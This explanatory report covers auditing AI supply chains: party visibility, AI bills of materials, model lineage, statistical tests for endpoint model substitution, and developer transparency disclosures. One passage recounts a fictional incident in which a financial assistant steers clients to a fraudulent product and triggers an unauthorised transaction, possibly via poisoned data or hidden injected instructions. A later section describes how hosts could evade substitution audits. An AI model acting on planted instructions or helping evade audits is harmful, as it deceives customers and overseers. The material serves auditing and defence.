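# How far internal audit, documentation and external scrutiny can reveal AI model behaviour across supply chains

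## Who is in an AI supply chain and what each party can see

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations and components that produce an AI product's behaviour, from the data behind a model to the service a customer uses. Few companies build all of it. One trains a general-purpose model, another rents out the computers that run it, and a software firm may adapt the model to a particular trade, add filters and sell the result to a business that puts its own name on it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) traces this division of labour back to shared datasets and paid labelling. The division sped up after 2022, when general-purpose models spared businesses the cost of training their own.

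For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers and ran automated searches of news stories, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. They found about 9,700 organisations with ties of supply, finance, ownership, partnership or competition. They call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something the other's AI work depends on, and they call the recipient downstream. A firm that fine-tunes a model is therefore downstream of the model's maker and upstream of its own clients. Some links form loops, as when user data goes back to improve the model. Public documents omit private deals, so the map cannot show the contracts that determine who may inspect what.

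AI supply chains commonly include an upstream developer, which trains a model that others build on, and a downstream deployer, which puts a product containing someone else's model into use. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government text, points out that these roles can overlap, since a deployer that fine-tunes a model also becomes a developer.

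A component is any part that shapes the product's behaviour. Components include the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message), filters, databases that supply facts for an answer, and tools such as a payment function. How many components an auditor counts depends on what access the auditor has. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service. It looks like a single component from outside, but someone with internal access sees a model plus filters, review queues and customisation layers.

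A model's behaviour is therefore different from a product's. The model's behaviour is its response to an input that reaches it directly, while the product's behaviour is whatever reaches the user after all the other components have acted. A filter can stop a harmful answer from the model, and an out-of-date document can make a sound model give wrong advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, uses the term "abstraction error" for testing one part and drawing conclusions about the whole.

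### An invented example: the bank's assistant

Developer A trains a language model and licenses it to cloud company B, which runs it on its own servers. Vendor C, which makes software for banks, uses B's service to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of banking conversations) and adds filters on its inputs and outputs. Bank D buys C's package, writes a system prompt, connects its policy documents and account tools, and puts the assistant in its app. Customers see only D's logo, and A may not know that D is using its model.

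The bank is fictional, but its arrangement is common. The UK's financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published their fourth survey of the sector as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). Third-party AI featured in 53% of the systems that mattered most to firms (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, according to a Chinese news report on the survey (凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). The figures are rough because they come from about 100 firms describing themselves.

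The table sets out a plausible division for the invented bank. Real contracts move the lines.

| Party | What it can observe | What it can change | What it learns only if told |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, model developer | Weights, training data, its own test results | The base model and its new versions | C's tuning data and filters; D's prompt and documents; customers' complaints |
| B, cloud host | Traffic, outages, serving settings, the model version in use | Hardware, serving software, compression of the model, when an old version goes offline | How A trained the model; whether an answer about D's policies is correct |
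| C, vendor | Its tuning data, filter rules and test results | The fine-tuning and the filters | A's training data; changes by A or B underneath its package; D's live conversations |
| D, bank | Its prompt, documents, tool records, conversations and complaints | The prompt, documents and tool permissions; whether the assistant stays on | Why the model answers as it does; what C's filters removed; when A or B changed something |
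| Customer or outside investigator | Questions sent, answers received, timing | Nothing directly | Everything else |

Much of this section follows the inventory of evidence in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which works through a fictional incident. An assistant at a financial advisory firm spends several weeks steering clients towards a fraudulent product, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted database entry, malicious instructions hidden in text that the model read, a model update, or weak controls on the transaction tool. The model provider can test the poisoning theory against its own training records. The firm can match its logs to its prompts and documents and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model's internals. A regulator that has only the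 harmful outputs must infer the cause from further probing, and its conclusion is much less certain.

### Why the parties know so little about each other

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied the "many hands" problem to computing. The problem is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that the contributors used to belong mostly to one organisation, which assembled the parts and could in principle account for them, but that now several organisations each keep control of a running service and data passes between them.

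Cobbe and colleagues' most useful idea for an auditor is the accountability horizon, the point in the chain beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, perhaps whom those companies deal with, and little past that. Bank D knows C and has probably heard of B, but it cannot assess how A built the model. A is also limited, because it cannot assess the risks of uses it has never heard of. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody knows enough about both production and use to carry out a reliable risk assessment, which is a problem for laws that require one.

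D could ask, but a large provider depends very little on any single customer. Cobbe and colleagues describe standard-form contracts in which providers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service and disclaim liability for what happens through its use. A supplier may also fail to disclose a risk because it does not know about it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes risks that a supplier keeps confidential from risks that the supplier has not noticed, and from risks that arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact. A stronger disclosure clause in D's contract would help with risks that suppliers keep confidential, but not with risks that no supplier has found.

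System prompts are a common example of this limited visibility. Every organisation in a chain can add its own instructions to the model, and *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from such prompts, notes that each can see only what it added itself. If C's package contains a standing instruction to keep answers short, D may spend weeks not knowing why its careful explanations never reach customers.

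The common proposal is for information to flow both ways between developers and deployers. NTIA wants developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on refinements and actual effects. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adds that deployers need a way to send a problem back to the supplier best placed to fix it.

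### Why auditing the parts one by one is not enough

Even if all four companies opened their records, an auditor could not safely approve the product just because A's model, B's hosting, C's filters and D's documents each passed a separate check. Neumann and Singh give three properties of AI supply chains that explain why.

The first is non-modularity. Hopkins and colleagues compare modular parts to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, and AI components to ingredients in a blended soup. Fine-tuning alters the model itself, and nothing in the resulting model shows which behaviour came from A's data and which from C's. Different sets of upstream components can produce the same final behaviour, so observing the behaviour is not enough to identify its source.

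Neumann and Singh add that publishing the model's weights would not remove opacity, the limited view already described, because the software around an open model can stay closed.

The remaining property, dynamism, means the chain can differ from one request to the next. If C's filter sends any message that mentions fraud down a separate path, a tester who never mentions fraud won't test that path. Agents, which are AI systems that choose their own tools as they work, add more possible paths.

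Neumann and Singh call it a cascade when one component's output changes what the next one does, so that effects build up along the chain. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a model writes a crisis response, so a passing remark ends up as a formal report. They examine cascades across components to find how the effect built up, and across organisations to find who controlled each step and so who might have to repair it.

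Something similar could happen at the bank. Suppose the assistant starts telling customers that they are too late to dispute a card payment when they still have time. D's documents include an old leaflet with a shorter deadline and a newer one that corrects it. A's latest model version gives briefer answers and tends to quote one source where it used to quote both. C's filter removes phrases that resemble legal advice, such as "you may still have a right to a refund". No single company's records explain the wrong answer, because the model does well on A's tests, the filter works as C designed it, and D's documents contain the right deadline.

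According to Neumann and Singh, most current audits would miss such a fault or fail to explain it. Model audits examine the model, or one component at a time, outside any particular deployment. Application audits may detect the wrong answer but usually cannot identify which combination of components produced it. Neumann and Singh base their argument on illustrations and a short literature survey, and do not measure how often cascades cause harm. They also accept that some components remain separable, and they want cascade audits to complement model audits. Checking each part is still worthwhile for the bank, but the assistant can be faulty even if every part passes.

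There is firmer evidence on a narrower point, which is how badly information can degrade as companies pass it along. Hopkins and colleagues consider a chain in which each company must explain a prediction, such as a hiring score, without direct access to its supplier's model. Each takes the supplier's explanation (an estimate of how much each input mattered) and combines it with an explanation of its own step. Every estimate contains some error. For a single line of *d* models they prove that the expected squared error at the bottom is at most

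*C*^(*d*−1) × (error at the top) + *K* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2)),

where *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and on the noise in each estimate. When *C* is greater than one, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain. They then simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data. Relayed explanations drifted further from direct ones as the chains became longer or wider, and a person who followed a relayed explanation would have had to change more about themselves to reverse a decision. These are toy models, and the theorem does not cover a chatbot's prose. The underlying difficulty is the bank's too, though: D has to rely on what C reports about a model that neither of them built.

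### Internal audit, documentation and external scrutiny

An auditor has three sources of information about such a product. One is internal audit, a check of an organisation's systems and practices by its own staff, separate from the people who built them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an end-to-end framework for it. Internal auditors can have close access to the evidence, but they work for the company they are judging, and their access normally doesn't extend beyond it.

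Documentation is what an organisation writes down for others. It includes contracts, change notices, system cards (a developer's published reports on a model's tests, limits and safeguards) and AI bills of materials, which list a product's components in machine-readable form. Companies can share documentation with each other, but readers have to trust the organisation that wrote it.

External scrutiny is testing, review or investigation by outsiders, whether the company invited them, the law required them or they came unasked. Its reach depends on access, and the literature sorts access into levels:

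- Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) regards it as the weakest form of access to a trained model and the least that an informative audit needs.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words.
- White-box access means being able to inspect the weights and the internal activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer.
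- Employee-level access puts an embedded evaluator inside the developer, with some of the systems, documents and colleagues that its staff have. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a version in which auditors use company devices and secure rooms under a duty of confidentiality.

Unlike the other kinds of access, employee-level access can reveal a company's internal decisions. An embedded evaluator might read an email in which someone decided to skip a test, which an outsider with the model's weights might never see. But the evaluator might not have permission to access the weights.

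Later papers generally take the colour terms from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, but usage varies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sometimes count the model's written reasoning as part of black-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it under grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for access to the deployment's logs and prompts with no view inside the model. By their definition, bank D has grey-box access to its own assistant, although by the definition in the list above it has only black-box access to the model inside it. To know what the term means in an audit report, a reader needs the list of what the auditor actually received.

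Charnock and colleagues also distinguish access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed for the evaluation. An evaluator with full access to the weights may learn less than the term "full access" suggests if they have no information about the training data and only four days to finish.

### What counts as a repair

Finding a fault matters to customers only if someone then fixes it. Remediation means changing the model or the product, notifying the people affected, and checking that the change worked.

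A repair can take too long or miss some of the affected products and people. The exposure window runs from the moment a fault begins to affect people until the last affected product is corrected, so it includes the weeks before anyone notices. If A corrects its model on Monday, C may still have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version, and B may go on serving the old one to other clients. D may have customers who gave up a valid claim because of what the assistant told them, and A's correction does not change their situation.

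Poor visibility plausibly affects both how quickly and how fully a fault is repaired. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a downstream company may learn of a supplier's fault only by noticing odd behaviour, and may then struggle to work out where it arose and what to do about it. How much of a product's behaviour can internal audit, documentation and external scrutiny together reveal, and how far does the behaviour they miss delay repairs or leave them unfinished?

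## Finding out which models and components a product contains

Bank D has to know what its assistant contains before it can decide what to test. It has to list the components, find the version and origin of each, and check whether the list is accurate. D can list its own system prompt, policy documents and account tools. It has to ask C about the model, the fine-tuning and the filters, and C may have to ask B and A.

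The list should also show which components depend on each other. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that many of these dependencies are not recorded in any file. For example, a search index of D's documents works only with the embedding model that turned those documents into searchable numbers. If C updates the embedding model but keeps the old index, the assistant still answers, but it draws on less relevant passages and no error message appears.

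### What an AI bill of materials records

The usual format for the list is an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the packages in a program and helps companies work out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes a basic set of fields for each model and dataset, alongside a full software bill of materials. The table shows the main fields, filled in for the bank's model.

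| Field | Entry for the bank's model | How D can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | The names that A and C each use, with release dates | Ask B which version it is serving |
| Hash | A short string computed from the model file, which changes if the file changes | D has no copy of the file, so B has to compute it |
| Supplier | C | Contract |
| Origin | A | Confirmation from A, or statistical tests |
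| Lineage | C's fine-tuned version of A's model, plus anything A built on | C's records for the last step, A's for earlier ones |
| Licence | A's terms and C's terms | Read both |
| Training data | C's banking conversations; "unknown" for A's data | C's records; for A's data, usually only A's word |

Some entries in the AIBOM will stay blank. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so gaps are common for the most widely used models. They want the AIBOM to mark each gap as a "known unknown". If researchers later find a harmful dataset, D would then know to ask A about it, whereas a missing row might lead D to assume that its product isn't affected.

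Companies have not agreed on what an AIBOM must include. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published 48 "minimum elements" in 2026 but made none mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson consider some of these, such as "security controls", too open-ended to fill in consistently. As one interim measure, they suggest a contract term that requires a supplier to keep its own inventory and answer questions from it. D could then ask C whether anything in the package derives from a particular model, but it would have to trust the answer.

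An AIBOM can meet the requirements of its format and still contain little information about the model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examines AIBOMs generated automatically for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Every file had the required fields, but these do little more than identify the model. Information about limitations, environmental impact and responsible use was sparse or missing. A check of the format alone would probably pass all these files, so D should read the entries.

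Even an accurate AIBOM does not describe what the system is doing at a particular moment. For instance, an agent may use a tool that the AIBOM does not list.

### Why a model's lineage is hard to trace

An outsider can often check ordinary software by repeating the build. Compiling the same source code in the same environment should give an identical file with the same hash, so a mismatch is a sign of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this check fails for models because training is non-deterministic. Processors finish parallel calculations in a varying order, which causes small rounding differences that build up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. A matching hash can show that a company is serving the file the developer released, but it doesn't show how the developer made that file. If an attacker had corrupted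 the training run, the developer would have signed the corrupted model as genuine.

A model can also have several parents. Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training, while distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher". An auditor looking for the source of a fault has to trace every parent. The main schemes for signing software builds cannot represent multiple parents, because they are designed for repeatable steps with a single parent.

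Another difficulty is that part of the assembly happens while the service is running. A host may quantise a model (store its weights at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run) and keep serving it under the original name. Cesarano and Monperrus propose labelling every answer with the identifiers of the model, prompt, index and filter settings that produced it, but mainstream serving software does not do this. D can at least log the versions of its own prompt and documents, along with any version label that C passes on.

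These gaps matter when someone finds a fault early in the supply chain. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train several image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to those models.

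Conventional software packages are easier to trace than models, even in large numbers. Cesarano and Monperrus chose 48 open-source projects that production AI systems use and counted 11,508 packages that those projects depend on. They could do this because package managers record dependencies, but nothing comparable makes model developers record which existing models they built on.

### How much lineage is missing on Hugging Face

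Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent in a metadata tag, but does not require them to. *TensorDex* (2026) covers all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026, of which 74.2% had no lineage metadata. Among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, since a model trained from scratch has no parent to name.

The written description sometimes fills the gap. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a simple test of this on 2,055 cases, nearly all of them fine-tuned models, whose parents the researchers already knew. They removed the metadata tags, extracted every model name from the description and took the first as the parent, which was correct in 54% of cases. Reading the description is therefore worthwhile, but this method would have left D without the correct answer nearly half the time, even for models with a known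 parent.

Training data is harder to find. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, started with 152,246 models, most of them "liked" by at least one user, and could link 39,942 (26%) to identifiable datasets. Among applications using models with proper copyright notices, only 5.75% kept those notices, so an auditor will seldom find a model's name in an application's legal notices.

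Software can infer some of the missing entries. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half the entries for licence and for method of reuse (fine-tuning, merging and so on) were empty. They trained classifiers to predict the missing values from each model's tags and configuration file, which lists settings such as the number of layers. This raised the number of traceable chains of reuse from 31,795 to 131,788. The added links are predictions, so an auditor still needs to check them.

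Many people who publish or use models do not trace a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 publishers and 95 users of models, and found that only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users did so. The samples are small and consist of people who chose to answer an email.

*TensorDex* describes users copying metadata from other repositories or editing it in ways that misstate a model's lineage, so a completed parent tag still needs checking. None of these studies measures how often completed tags are wrong.

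### A confirmed case: Cursor and Kimi

In March 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Cursor left out of its announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that can record the messages between an application and a server, and had seen a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" suggested reinforcement learning, a form of further training that rewards good results.

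Cursor soon confirmed it. On 20 March Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, wrote that about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Dataconomy also quotes the co-founder Aman Sanger as saying, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot said in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced the same day, that Cursor had used Kimi through another company, the hosting firm Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor later named the base model itself, in Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* on the company's website.

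Fynn's method depended on luck, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception in its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well. The identifier was also just a label that Cursor could have changed before launch. Confirmation from both companies settled the matter. Until then, a customer who relied on the announcement would have listed Cursor in an AIBOM as both the model's supplier and its origin.

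### Testing the origin of a set of weights

An auditor who can read a model's weights can use them to check its origin instead of relying on labels. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares a model with a library of possible parents, using the fact that fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. The tool samples weights at the same positions in both models and calculates the cosine between the two lists of weights, which is close to 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In one check, a compressed copy of a model scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

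The tool combines this measure with three others into a probability. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and treats results between 0.50 and 0.90 as inconclusive. On a test set of real models, it picked the right parent in all 13 cases and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. These are small samples. If the comparisons were independent, an actual false-match rate of nearly 3% would still be consistent with zero errors in 107.

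It can also estimate the recipe of a merged model. Merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so if *y* is the sample from the merged model and *x*₁, *x*₂, … are the samples from its possible parents, then

*y* ≈ *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …, with the *α* values adding up to 1.

The tool finds the *α* values that fit best. For a model whose creator had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The auditor has to supply the right candidate parents, because the method can only divide the merged model among the parents it is given.

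The tool misses some relationships between models. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. No comparison of weights can detect distillation, because the student model learns from the teacher model's answers and does not reuse its weights.

Even a strong match between two models' weights may not settle whether one was derived from the other. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore describe their tool's results as statistically consistent with derivation, and never as proof of it.

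### Testing which model an endpoint serves

Bank D has only black-box access to the model, through an address, or endpoint, that B or C provides. A host could save money through model substitution, which means answering some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin turned the detection of substitution into a statistical problem in 2024, under the name model equality testing. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint's answers come from the same probability distribution as answers from a trusted copy of the model. Their test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

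MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are two answers from the trusted copy, *y* and *y*′ are two from the endpoint, E is the average over many such pairs, and *k* measures how similar two answers are. A simple *k* counts the positions where both answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If both sources serve the same model, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, so the result is close to zero. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the result is larger than chance would normally produce.

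*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a successor that needs only one answer from the endpoint for each prompt. The auditor uses the trusted copy to generate several answers to the same prompt, scores them along with the endpoint's answer, and notes where the endpoint's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. Too many high or low ranks suggest a different model.

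Both tests have trouble with honest variation. Hosts choose different temperatures (a setting that makes answers more or less random), add penalties for repetition or insert a default system prompt, and often document none of it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore use a broader null hypothesis, that the endpoint serves the advertised model under some legitimate configuration. They run each answer through their own copy of the advertised model and calculate how surprising it is:

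*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

For each token, *s*ₜ measures how improbable the token is under the model, *H*ₜ is the expected value of that measure and *σ*ₜ² is its variance. The auditor then chooses one temperature for the whole batch that brings the sum of the answers' *z* scores as close to zero as possible. Honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this step removes most of their effect, but a substitute model still leaves individual answers that look odd. The auditor flags the endpoint if the number of answers with *z* above 3 exceeds a limit set using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

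The table gives the share of simulated audits that detected substitution for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, with 200 requests and ordinary user settings.

| Substitute | 5% of requests substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
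| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The test is good at detecting a switch to a different model but can fail completely when the substitute is the previous release of the same model. This is a problem for D because a host could plausibly keep an old version running without saying so. Mei and colleagues created the substitution themselves by mixing answers from two models, so their results don't show how many hosts are dishonest. They also report that the two earlier tests detected nothing at 10% substitution with 200 requests, although they ran their own adaptations of those tests and set the limits for the same range of honest settings.

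On 26 ordinary endpoints, the test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. But one host openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. C's package might trigger the same alarm even if the model hasn't changed, so D should test B's endpoint directly if it can.

A more basic obstacle for D is that the test needs a local copy of the advertised model, and A has not published the weights. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses a trusted endpoint as its reference instead. The auditor records a fingerprint at that endpoint, based on the limits of what the model knows, and checks other endpoints against that fingerprint. D could do this if A offered direct access and A's own endpoint really served the advertised model.

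### A worked example: comparing refusal rates

Suppose D can reach the model through both A and B, and suspects that B's version refuses more harmless questions. It sends *n* prompts to each endpoint and counts the refusals. The null hypothesis is that the two true refusal rates are equal, and the test statistic is

*z* = (*p̂*₁ − *p̂*₂) / √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*),

where *p̂*₁ and *p̂*₂ are the observed rates and *p̄* is their average. At the 5% level, D rejects the null hypothesis if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen about one time in twenty if the rates were equal.

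D must decide how many prompts to send before it starts. Suppose that it wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a difference between true rates of 2% and 5%. The standard approximation is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. This gives 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585. A slightly more careful formula gives 588, so D should plan for about 590 prompts per endpoint. It would then expect about 12 refusals from one and 30 from the other. With 100 prompts per endpoint, it would detect the difference only about one time in five.

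The calculation assumes independent prompts, so sending ten questions 59 times each would not be enough. D should also choose its measure in advance, because comparing ten unrelated measures at the 5% level would give it about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

A significant result would show that the two endpoints behave differently, but a filter or hidden prompt could cause the difference. Equal refusal rates would not prove that the models are the same, since two different models can refuse equally often.

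### How a provider can defeat the tests

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines several ways a provider can avoid detection, including mixing answers from the two models at random. If B sent only 10% of requests to the model that refuses 5% of the time, its overall refusal rate would be 2.3%, and D would need about 37,000 prompts per endpoint to detect the difference. This is why Mei and colleagues look for individual odd answers instead of comparing averages.

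A provider can also recognise a well-known set of test questions and send those to the advertised model. D can make this harder by using an ordinary account and asking questions that resemble its customers' own. If the provider withholds token probabilities, D cannot run tests that need them, but it can still run tests that use only text.

Quantisation is harder to detect because the compressed model behaves much like the original. API-TAIL flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights, a heavy form of compression, in at most 1.3% of audits on short answers. Whether compression counts as substitution depends on what B promised, so D's contract should specify the precision of the weights as well as the model's name.

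If B cooperated, D could rely less on statistics, because there are ways to verify which model produced an answer despite small numerical differences between machines. B would have to build such a method into its service, and it has little reason to do so for a single bank.

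## Reading what the developer has documented

Once bank D knows that its assistant contains a fine-tuned version of A's model, it can read what A has written about that model. A has run tests that D could not run itself, so reading about them may save D a lot of work and help it learn which kinds of answer need the closest checking. But D has to work out what A tested, and whether the results still apply now that C has fine-tuned the model.

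### What each document contains and who can read it

Developers usually publish a model card or system card when they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a model card as a structured description of a model, and a system card as an explanation of how a complex system works that details its architecture. Large developers use the two names interchangeably, so A's system card describes A's model, not the bank's assistant.

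The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI across the European Union, requires three further documents from companies that provide general-purpose models.

| Document | What it contains | Who can read it | What D can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended uses, basic properties, test scores, known limitations | Anyone | What A designed the model to do and where A found it weak |
| System card | A longer account of capability tests, risk tests and safeguards | Anyone | Which harms A tested for and which safeguards it relies on |
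| EU technical documentation | Architecture, training process, training data, computing power, test results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing directly |
| EU downstream documentation | Capabilities, limitations, technical requirements, type and origin of training data | Companies that build AI systems on the model | Whether the model suits the product, if C shares the document |
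| EU training-content summary | Main sources of the training data | Anyone | Which main sources A used |

D cannot learn from these documents whether the assistant will give customers the correct deadline for disputing a payment, since that also depends on D's leaflets and C's filters. A's system card might include a score for how faithfully the model follows a document in its prompt. A poor score would be a reason for D to test the assistant heavily on questions about its leaflets, but a good score would be less reassuring, since C's fine-tuning could have changed the behaviour.

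### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point and covers a specific disclosure, such as the size of a company's training data. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

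The mean score on the Index was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. They also scored low on how people use their models (25%) and on the computing power used in training (26%).

Some individual indicators matter more to D than the total. All 13 companies published a change log, but six did not disclose a versioning protocol, the rules for numbering and retiring versions of a model. Twelve published results of capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader cannot tell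 whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

The fall from 58 to about 40 is hard to interpret because the Index changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators the same, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They also made several indicators stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A company could therefore publish the same information in both years and lose points.

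The Index also covered a different group of companies in 2025. Nine companies appear in both editions, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. Judging by their published scores, the mean for those nine fell by only five or six points, so most of the 17-point drop comes from this change in coverage. The four newcomers scored between 14 and 32. Anthropic and Mistral submitted their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports compiled by the researchers tend to score about half as high as those submitted by companies.

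The disclosures that particular companies stopped making are firmer evidence. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. Amazon had promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch, but it published no versioning protocol for its newer Nova models. The lack of a published protocol could affect D directly, because D's own tests become out of date whenever the model changes without notice.

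Stanford CRFM's page for the Index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still showed the 2025 edition as the latest in early December 2026. The scores therefore describe companies' disclosures about models such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced. They also measure only whether a company disclosed something, so a company can score well for disclosing that its model is unsafe.

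### Whether a report explains its tests

A test score is useful to D only if D knows how A obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting results from benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions, that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the exact version tested, the safeguards active during the test, the scoring method and how well human experts performed. D could ask for the same details about a test of financial advice.

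In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually assessed each test separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They then sent their findings to the companies for comment.

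For each criterion, they also picked out the best example from any of the reports. Even by this generous measure, the reports fully met only 8 of 23 criteria and partly met another 8. The documentation for any single test scored lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another. The equivalent figure was at most 11 of 23 for the Claude report and at most 5 of 19 for the Gemini report.

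None of the three reports included an example question from the benchmarks or a full account of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers use to get a model's best performance. Without that account, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort in testing. No company stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

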